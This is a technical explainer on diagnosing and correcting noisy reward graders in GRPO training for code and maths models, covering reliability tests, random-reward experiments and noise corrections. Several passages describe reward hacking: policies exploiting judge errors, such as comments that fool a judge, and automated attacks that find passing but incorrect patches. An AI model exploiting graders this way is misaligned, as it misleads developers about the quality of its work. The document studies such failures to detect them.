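On average, the update still favors correct programs. In a large group, correct programs have an average advantage of +0.2 and wrong ones −0.2, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect grader. In a group of four correct and four wrong programs, the correct ones receive more reward 59% of the time, the wrong ones receive more 17% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Any single update is unreliable, but thousands of them together push the model towards correct code.

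Grading the same program repeatedly and taking the majority verdict distinguishes this grader from a coin flip. If the grader's errors change at random from one grading to the next, the majority of 25 verdicts is right about 85% of the time, while a majority of coin flips is right only half the time, however many flips are made.

A reward can also be useless without any random noise. A judge that always prefers the shortest program ranks a group of programs the same way every time, but if length is unrelated to correctness, the ranking carries no information about which programs are correct. Repeated grading can therefore show that a reward is noisy, but to show that it is uninformative, we have to compare it with something already known about the programs.

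### Regrading the same rollouts

The easiest test is to grade the same programs again. The developer saves rollouts from training, for example eight for each of 50 tasks, and has the judge score each one four times with the prompt and settings used in training. Subtracting each task's average score removes the differences between tasks, which GRPO ignores. If little of the remaining variance is consistent across gradings, within-group reliability is low and run error causes most of the variation in the advantages.

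The groups should contain both correct and wrong programs. If all eight rollouts are equally good, even an excellent judge's small run errors make up all the variance in its scores. The size of the run error matters too. A judge that gives every rollout a 7 on every reading has no run error, but its scores are saturated.

Regrading measures noise well but is poor at detecting a small amount of information in a very noisy verdict. In the example with 40% errors, two verdicts on the same program agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 2,500 programs, each graded twice. If the developer knows which programs are correct, about 100 programs are enough to detect the same information. High agreement between repeated verdicts also doesn't prove that a reward is informative.

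Several research teams have regraded code. Klishevich and colleagues regraded commits, and Wang and colleagues regraded benchmark programs. Neither experiment used a group of rollouts from one policy, so for code graders, the within-group version of the test is still a proposal.

### Pairs with a known order

A developer can also create pairs of programs in which one is known to be better. For example, the developer can take a correct `largest(xs)` that returns `max(xs)` and make a copy that returns `max(xs + [0])`. Running both on lists of negative numbers confirms that the copy is worse. This check is necessary because some edits that look like bugs don't change what a program does. The judge then scores the two versions in separate calls, as it would in training.

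Suppose the judge scores the original higher in 45 of 100 pairs and lower in 15, and ties on the other 40. Chance alone would split the 60 untied pairs about 30 to 30, with a standard error of about 4. The observed 45 is nearly four standard errors above 30, so the scores contain information even though the judge got the order right less than half the time.

When a judge scores correct programs against buggy copies of them, an even split would indicate noise. A large share of ties would indicate that the scale is too coarse to show the difference. If the judge scores the buggy copies higher more often, it has a systematic error. For example, in Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the wrong program higher more often than the right one.

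To test a judge's maintainability scores, the developer can replace clear variable names with random letters or paste in a duplicate of a helper function, then run the tests to confirm that the code still behaves the same way. Making one, two or four such changes shows how many it takes to move the scores. A harmless edit, such as different line breaks, serves as a control. If it moves the scores as much as the damaging edits do, the judge is probably reacting to the change in the code's appearance.

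The main weakness of this test is that inserted bugs may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. A judge could catch every altered boundary check and still miss the misunderstood requirements that cause most of the policy's failures. Jiang and colleagues' right-and-wrong pairs and Wang and colleagues' deliberate defects show that tests with a known correct order work on code graders, but inserting defects into the current policy's rollouts is only a proposal.

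Ordinary pairs can also miss loopholes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend testing model-based graders with inputs designed to fool them. They cite a similar audit of test suites, in which an automated attacker, allowed repeated attempts, found a passing but known-incorrect patch for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Such a result proves that a loophole exists, but the policy may never find it.

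### An oracle on the policy's own programs

The most direct test compares the reward with an oracle on programs that the policy wrote during training. For each task with both correct and wrong rollouts, the developer subtracts the grader's acceptance rate for the wrong rollouts from its rate for the correct ones, then averages the differences over tasks. An average near 0 means the grader's verdicts carry little or no information about which of a task's rollouts are correct.

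Pooling all the tasks instead can make a useless reward look good. Suppose half the rollouts come from easy tasks, where 90% of programs are correct, and half from hard tasks, where 10% are. The judge accepts 90% of programs on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Across all tasks, it accepts 82% of correct programs and 18% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.64. Within every task J is 0, so a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from this judge about which programs work.

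The timing of the measurement matters because the policy's programs change during training. Gupta and Joshi propose that researchers report J, or the two error rates, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a run that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising, so a check only at the first step would have missed the problem.

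Even a clearly positive J doesn't guarantee that training will help. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the answers in the accuracy test were correct, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should only slow learning, so the decline suggests that those judges made systematic errors.

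The oracle's mistakes also distort the measured J. If the oracle mislabels a random 20% of the programs in the first example, the measured J falls from 0.2 to 0.12. If the oracle and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, the measured J can be too high. The programs they disagree on are therefore worth inspecting by hand, as Zhang did with the false positives from a leaky test suite.

Zhang's study also comes closest to running this test in full on code, since it followed a test suite's errors from the first quarter of training to the last. Plesner and colleagues compared language-model graders with real tests on programs written during training. For an LLM judge of code, measuring J within groups both early and late in training remains a proposal.

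### How many programs are enough?

A small sample can't distinguish a weak reward from an uninformative one. When the grader accepts 60% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, the standard error of J is:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / number correct + 0.4 × 0.6 / number wrong)

| Correct programs | Wrong programs | Standard error | J = 0.2, in standard errors from zero | 95% interval if the measured J is 0.2 |
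|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.069 | 2.9 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.139 | 1.4 | −0.07 to 0.47 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.115 | 1.7 | −0.03 to 0.43 |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance with 100 programs of each kind, but a useless grader could plausibly produce the same J with 25 of each. The last row also has 200 programs, but its estimate is much less precise because only 20 of them are wrong. This imbalance is common late in training, when the policy solves most of its tasks.

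Proving that a reward has no information takes more data than proving that it has some. If 25 programs of each kind give a measured J of exactly 0, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.28 to +0.28. Narrowing that range to ±0.05 takes about 770 programs of each kind. With less data, the developer can say that the reward is weak but not that it is pure noise.

These figures assume that the grader's errors on different programs are independent. Rollouts for the same task often share errors, so 200 programs from 25 tasks may provide less information than 200 programs from 200 tasks. A developer can get a safer interval by recalculating J many times, each time on whole tasks sampled at random with replacement.

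### Training on shuffled rewards

To measure the reward's effect on a policy, which none of these tests does, the developer can train one policy on the real rewards and another on the same grader's rewards shuffled within each group.

If three of eight rollouts pass, shuffling the rewards within the group still produces three advantages of +1.29 and five of −0.77, but assigns them to rollouts at random. Groups whose rewards are all equal don't change, and the updates keep their usual strength. Shuffling therefore removes only the connection between the rewards and the programs. If the policy trained on real rewards does no better than the one trained on shuffled rewards over several runs, the grader's ranking probably contributed little.

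Coin flips are a cruder control. In a third of the groups, a real grader may give every rollout the same score, which produces no update. Coin flips almost never give all eight rollouts the same score, so the two runs would differ in the number of updates as well as in the information the scores carry.

A third set of runs, trained on the oracle's verdicts, tests whether the experiment can detect a good reward. If these policies do no better than those trained on shuffled rewards, the experiment couldn't have detected one. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a baseline that rewards only the format of the answer. For code, that could mean rewarding any program that parses. If policies trained on a judge's rewards do no better than this baseline, the judge may have taught them little beyond writing valid syntax.

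Each control needs several runs with different random seeds, because training on random rewards is erratic. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the language model OLMo-2 eight times on arithmetic with random rewards. The model started at 13.5% accuracy, and four of the runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. These four runs account for most of the average gain of 26.8 points. If each run has an even chance of such a jump, there is a 25% chance that neither of two control runs shows it, but only a 3% chance that none of five does.

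Researchers have trained code models on random rewards, whereas shuffling a code grader's real scores within groups is a proposal. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, training on an informative reward with a J of 0.3 led the model to solve only about seven more of 594 problems than training on the reward with a J of 0. A comparison with few runs or problems could easily have missed that difference.

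### Plotting the reward beside an oracle score

One way to monitor training with fewer resources is to score the policy with an oracle about every 50 steps on held-out tasks and plot the scores beside the training reward.

The average of a purely random reward can't rise during training, because nothing the policy does affects it. If the training reward climbs steadily over many steps, it depends on something in the programs, though this may be a comment that fools the judge. If the reward climbs while the oracle score stays flat or falls, the grader probably has an exploitable error.

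A flat reward curve is harder to interpret, because a large improvement in the policy can look like a small drift in the reward. In the example with a J of 0.2, the average reward is 0.50 when half the programs are correct. If training raises the correct share to 80%, the average reward rises only to 0.56.

The oracle score can also hide changes because it is an average. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that trained on their own majority answers. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% from unsolved to solved, yet the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. A breakdown by problem would show these losses.

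Plesner et al. and Zhang both tracked a training reward alongside a more trusted score on code. When Plesner et al. used their smaller grader, the reward kept rising while the policy's score on real tests fell, so noise alone cannot explain the result.

### Random rewards that improved a maths model

A policy can improve even when the reward it is trained on contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO and several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems.

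| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each answer had a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but more slowly. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% made little difference to the final result. With groups of 16, a chance of 0.1% leaves more than 98% of groups without any reward. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change, as expected.

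Other model families gained little or got worse. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved clearly only with more informative rewards, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models benefited from wrong labels but less reliably from random rewards. The gains also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

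Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. The model already did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Across the different rewards, 58% of the accuracy gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

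An experiment supports this account. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points, so the habit helps only a model that is already good at it.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines in such papers. They argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat better prompting of the same model, which requires no training.

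### Clipping, contamination or model strength?

Shao and colleagues point out that rewarding mostly correct answers does not explain the result. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so when most of the model's answers are correct, most of the rewarded ones and most of the penalised ones are correct too, and the two effects cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, keeps random updates from cancelling exactly. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. Because likely tokens can gain more probability, random updates may gradually strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code. The first version of the paper presented this as a hypothesis, while the abstract of the February 2026 revision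 gives it as their explanation.

Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain over 650 steps. Results varied a lot between seeds, though, and some runs improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got a different result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped part.

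That calculation is weaker than it looks because it compares the sizes of the two contributions rather than their averages. Under random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in random directions and largely cancels, while a small push that always favours likely tokens could build up over hundreds of steps. The gains without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but both groups compared small numbers of very erratic runs.

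Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before training. Gupta and Joshi report supporting evidence from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on useless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit this explanation.

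Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit more. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving when they trained it on harder problems. These results show that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, since the smaller Qwen model may be contaminated too. Contamination may still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of it in the models behind the improved Llama.

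Their mathematical argument also leaves a gap, because it can explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards but not why they improve. It shows that random rewards lose less of the useful signal when most answers in a group are already correct. In a group of 16, the expected loss is 4 units of advantage with eight correct answers and 1.75 with fourteen. But this loss is measured against a perfect reward, which also provides less signal when most answers are correct.

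Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the reported gains to details of the training algorithm and the evaluation.

In the most recent reply, Mao and colleagues trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its development. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test answers can't explain the gains. An early version barely improved even with correct rewards. A version from the end of pre-training, the long first stage of learning from general text, gained 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A version from soon afterwards, when the developers had begun training on higher-quality, more task-focused text, gained the average of 26.8 points mentioned earlier with random rewards.

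Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation directly. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same two sets of answers with the same random rewards, so both versions had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers. On average over 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 points with the first set and 13.7 with the second, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The later version's results varied widely, though, and a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80% accounts for nearly all of its average gain with the first set. The second set is therefore better evidence that the accuracy of the answers alone can't explain the gains.

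Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so training must have made it better at using skills it already had. They accept that training may have changed only something superficial, such as how reliably the model produces answers.

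The effect of random rewards also varied across twelve versions from the later stage of training. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10. Clipping, contamination and existing skill could each contribute in different models, and no experiment has fully separated them.

### What a training result can prove

A policy can improve even when its reward is uninformative. The code models that Rad and colleagues trained on random rewards hardly changed, but some of the later versions of OLMo-2 that Mao and colleagues trained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, improved with random rewards. A developer who sees a gain of a few points with a new LLM judge therefore needs to train the same model on shuffled or random rewards for comparison before crediting the judge.

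It also helps to use more than one model family, to include test problems written after the models' training data ended, and to measure how often the policy solves a problem at least once in many attempts. If only the single-attempt score rises, training may have made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. That can be useful, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the reward.

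A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that the reward is noise. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 versions solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. With the same correct rewards, the best run from the first reached 8.5% and the best run from the second reached 55%. Someone who trained only the first version might have wrongly blamed the grader. On the Python exercises, versions from before the later training stage gained little even from real test results.

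Hard tasks can cause the same confusion. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model of training, a policy with no chance of producing a correct program can't learn to produce one, regardless of the grader. If the chance is one in a thousand, a group of eight rollouts contains no correct program 99.2% of the time. Even a perfect grader then gives every rollout the same reward in almost every group, so the policy barely changes.

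The run may also be too short. Rad and colleagues estimate that a reward with a J of 0.2 needs about five times as many steps as a perfect one, so it would need about 7,000 steps to match their run with perfect verdicts. The grader may still be informative if a developer sees no change after 500 steps and stops.

### Matching results to diagnoses

The table shows the result to expect from each test, given enough programs and training runs. A real grader can match more than one row. For example, an LLM judge might have a lot of run error and also favour reassuring comments.

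| Diagnosis | Regrading within groups | Known-order pairs | J within groups | Real against shuffled rewards | Training reward and oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no information | Scores don't repeat | Even split | About 0 | No difference | Reward flat; oracle usually flat, but can rise in some models |
| Random noise, some information | Scores repeat weakly | Slightly better than even | Small but positive | Real slightly better | Both rise slowly |
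| Saturated scores | Almost no variance | Mostly ties | About 0 | No difference, few updates | Reward flat, often near its maximum or minimum |
| Systematic error | Scores repeat well | Wrong on particular kinds of code | Low or negative for those kinds | Depends on how common they are | Oracle levels off early |
| Exploitation | Scores repeat well | May look normal | Falls during training | Real eventually worse | Reward rises, oracle stalls or falls |
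| Informative reward | Scores repeat well | Mostly right | Clearly positive, early and late | Real clearly better | Both rise |

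## Which remedies have been shown to help?

Researchers have tested two main approaches in training. One keeps the grader and adjusts its rewards for its error rates, which suits random errors. The other replaces the grader or its data, which can also remove systematic errors. Most tests of reward adjustment used mathematics, and the gains with real graders were a few points. There is less evidence on code, but training with one reward model beat test-based training by up to 4 points.

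### Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

Random errors shrink the expected gap in reward between correct and wrong programs from 1 to J. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried two ways of undoing this on maths problems. The backward correction turns each verdict into an estimate of the reward that a perfect grader would give:

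corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29.

- A correct answer gets 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 on average.
- A wrong answer gets 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0 on average.

The corrected rewards are right on average, but a mistaken verdict now does more damage because the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers is 1/J. That gap is 1.4 here but would be 10 if J were 0.1. The developer also has to know both error rates, and mistakes in estimating them matter more as J shrinks. If J is 0.1 and the developer estimates it as 0.05, the gap is twice as large as it should be. When Cai and colleagues tested the backward correction, it did worse as they deliberately overstated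 the error rates.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies each answer's update by a weight:

- accepted: false negative rate
- rejected: false negative rate − 1

With the same grader, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A correct answer's average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and a wrong answer's is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose. The weights aren't divided by J, so they stay small even with a poor grader.

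However, both corrections only shift or stretch the rewards, and GRPO cancels this when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore dropped the division for both corrections and the mean subtraction for the forward one, which makes the source of any gain uncertain. If a grader rejects all eight answers in a group, ordinary GRPO does nothing, but the forward correction makes all eight less likely. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update before clipping, so some of the forward correction's benefit may come from dropping GRPO's rescaling.

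### Estimating the false negative rate through appeals

The rule-based checker in these experiments rarely accepted wrong answers but often rejected correct ones in an unexpected format. To estimate how often, Cai and colleagues sent a random 10% of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model that checks maths answers:

estimated false negatives = overturned rejections / share appealed

false negative rate = estimated false negatives / (estimated false negatives + accepted answers)

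Suppose the checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700. TinyV reviews 70 of the rejections and overturns 5, which suggests 50 false negatives among the 700. The estimated false negative rate is 50/(300 + 50), or about 14%.

This estimate assumes that every accepted answer is correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also overturned 5% of correct rejections, the estimate would rise to about 22%. For code, the first assumption is doubtful because weak test suites accept wrong programs.

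The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percent. With appeals, an overturned rejection also earned a reward.

| Model | Untrained | Checker | LLM judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
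| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Appeals without the correction did worse than the checker for three of the four models, even though they recovered some correct answers that the checker had rejected. Replacing the checker with the LLM judge gave worse results for every model. Compared with the checker, the forward correction raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts for two models and lowered it for the other two.

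The corrections produced much larger gains when the noise was synthetic. In one test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The gain was about 14 points, compared with 2.1 points when the same model was trained with the real checker.

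The uncorrected policy ended below its starting accuracy of 20.3%, which is surprising because the grader still favoured correct answers in both formats. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect an unstable baseline. With simpler noise that did not depend on format, both corrections came close to training on clean rewards.

### What "Noise-corrected GRPO" found

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the backward formula mainly to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They first flipped rewards at random on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without noise, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%. These are the results with noise, before and after correction:

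| J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71.1% → 71.8% | 60.1% → 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% → 70.6% | 53.0% → 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% → 68.3% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |

On MATH, a harder benchmark, noise with a J of 0.3 cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction raised it to only 31.6%. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 percentage points at the same noise level.

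In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the false positive rate, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, but does not change which rollouts the update favours. Multiplying the penalty's weight by J should have almost the same effect, but El Mansouri and colleagues do not report comparing the two.

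For ordinary GRPO, the correction also replaces the standard deviation of the rewards with an estimate of what it would be without noise. Otherwise, dividing by the noisy standard deviation would cancel the correction.

The next experiment used real reward models as graders, turning their scores into pass/fail verdicts. The graders' error rates were estimated on a set of reference answers, half of which had been corrupted by changing numbers or adding bugs. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than these, so the estimates could be wrong during training.

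| Task and policy | Reward model | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Maths, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath 7B | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath 7B | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
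| Code, Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains on code amount to about 56 of 3,765 test problems in one case and about 5 in the other. The reward model for code accepted 53% of the wrong programs in the calibration set.

The main runs may have made the noise look more harmful than it usually is, because they used no clipping, groups of only five rollouts, and a KL penalty, which can add to the harm from noise. In a shorter experiment with Llama-3.2-1B at a J of 0.7, standard clipping raised the uncorrected policy from 51.3% to 57.0%. The correction without clipping did only slightly better, at 58.0%, and the two together reached 61.0%.

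The results also contain an accidental measure of chance variation. In one version of GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards and then divided them by their standard deviation, which cancels the correction. These runs should therefore match the uncorrected ones apart from chance and rounding. In three comparisons, they differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points. The researchers interpret the largest difference as a harmful effect of correcting only the mean, but run-to-run variation is a better explanation. Gains of 2 or 3 points from single runs are therefore weak evidence.

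### Errors that these corrections can't remove

Both formulas give every accepted program the same value, so a wrong program that passes a weak test suite gets the same corrected reward as a correct one. Knowing the suite's average error rates doesn't help tell the two programs apart.

Corrections can even strengthen the effect of grading errors that coincide with the model's own mistakes. In the earlier example of a wrong reference answer, the grader rewards three of the six wrong rollouts and neither of the two correct ones, so J for that question is −0.5. If the developer corrects every question using an overall J of 0.7, Dr. GRPO's push towards the wrong answer becomes 1.43 times as strong.

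More generally, according to Cai and colleagues, some bias remains if errors depend on features of an answer other than its correctness and those features also affect how the policy updates. They recommend combining the correction with a better grader. Correcting the labels themselves has also worked, as when Zhu and Kang repaired database queries.

### A reward model trained on verified code problems

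In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a better grader for code. They first trained Qwen3-8B on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, and saved the programs it wrote during training. They then trained a reward model to score programs that passed every test above programs that failed any. The training pairs also included correct-looking programs written for a different problem, labelled as wrong.

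The researchers added two safeguards when they used the scores as rewards. A program that didn't parse got a reward of 0. Any other program got ln(1 + e^score), which is always positive, so code that parsed always got a higher reward than code that didn't.

These are average results on four coding benchmarks after training on DeepCoder:

| Source of reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
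| Tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

The CodeScaler reward model outperformed the tests by 1.6 and 4.2 points, while the other two reward models did worse than the tests. CodeScaler also did 0.6 to 2.2 points better on two sets of problems with automatically generated tests. SWE-RM, in contrast, worked best for coding agents when combined with test results.

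A model trained on test results can outperform the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores, which can rank programs even when all of them fail. The model may also benefit from having learned from an earlier training run on the same problems, which requires extra compute.

The quality of the labels used to train a reward model affected the policies it produced. On three benchmarks, a reward model trained on programs from problems with generated tests produced policies that scored 0.7 to 4.4 points lower than CodeScaler's. Counting a program as correct when it passed more than 70% of its tests also lowered the average score slightly, from 38.6% to 37.9%.

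Because CodeScaler doesn't need tests once it is trained, the researchers could add 20,000 generated problems that had no tests. This raised the 8B policy's average from 38.6% to 39.6%. The paper's headline gain of 14.64 points is that policy's improvement over the untrained model, not over one trained on tests. All four benchmarks measure whether code works, so the results don't show whether CodeScaler improves maintainability.

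### Measuring code quality with a program

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, addressed quality by replacing a judge's opinion with programmed analysis. Their library combines existing tools such as Pylint, which checks style and structure, with new checks for problems such as missing error handling. Each issue has a weight: 0.5 for information, 1 for low severity, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. The score is:

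quality = 1 / (1 + sum of the weights)

One low-severity issue cuts the score from 1 to 0.5. The full reward then combines three scores between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

These weights can give broken code a higher score than working code. A tidy program that fails every test gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has one medium issue gets 0.64.

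The researchers trained three small models on 200 generated Python problems, with and without the quality score. These are the results on held-out problems:

| Model | Quality | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Quality rose for all three models, but OLMo's programs passed fewer tests, which contradicts the paper's claim that correctness didn't suffer. Expert annotators checked whether the quality gain was real by comparing pairs of Qwen's programs without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the program from the model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs.

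The analysis takes less than a second and should give the same code the same score every time, so it removes run error. Fixed errors remain. For example, Pylint can detect a missing description but not a useless one:

```python
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return the result."""
    return max(xs)
```

The checks also can't detect whether a name is helpful or a design suits the rest of the project. One published program from the quality-trained Qwen model still computes a hash of its input but never uses the hash.

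### Where to spend a grading budget

A developer can also pay for more gradings, more rollouts or a better judge. The best choice depends on what a rollout costs. Suppose an LLM judge has a within-group reliability of 0.2 for a single grading, as in the earlier example, and each grading costs 1 unit. Run noise weakens the training signal. As a rough guide, 1,000 rollouts with a reliability of 0.5 are worth about 500 with perfect scores.

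The table compares two cases, each with a budget of 24,000 units. A coding agent's rollout takes 20 units because it has many steps, and a short function takes 0.25 units because the judge writes more than the policy does. Each cell gives the number of rollouts, then the equivalent number of perfectly graded rollouts.

| Gradings per rollout | Reliability | Coding agent | Short function |
|---|---|---|---|
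| 1 | 0.20 | 1,143 → 229 | 19,200 → 3,840 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1,000 → 500 | 5,647 → 2,824 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 828 → 573 | 2,595 → 1,796 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 667 → 533 | 1,477 → 1,182 |

For the agent, nine gradings per rollout are worth far more than spending the same money on further tasks. For the short function, one grading is enough. The best number under these assumptions is:

gradings per rollout = √((run variance / quality variance) × (rollout cost / grading cost))

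This gives √(4 × 20) ≈ 9 for the agent and √(4 × 0.25) = 1 for the function. These values are calculated rather than taken from training results, and they account only for run error. Repeating a deterministic analyser's grading gains nothing.

Extra rollouts can go to new tasks or to larger groups. Larger groups help most on hard tasks. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one correct program 34% of the time, and a group of sixteen does 56% of the time.

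A better judge is worth its price mainly if it makes fewer fixed errors. Suppose a better judge costs five times as much per grading and has a quarter of the run variance. For the agent, the same budget buys 960 rollouts with a reliability of 0.5, equivalent to about 480 rollouts graded without run noise. Using the cheaper judge to grade each rollout four times gives the equivalent of 500, so reducing run noise alone doesn't justify the higher price.
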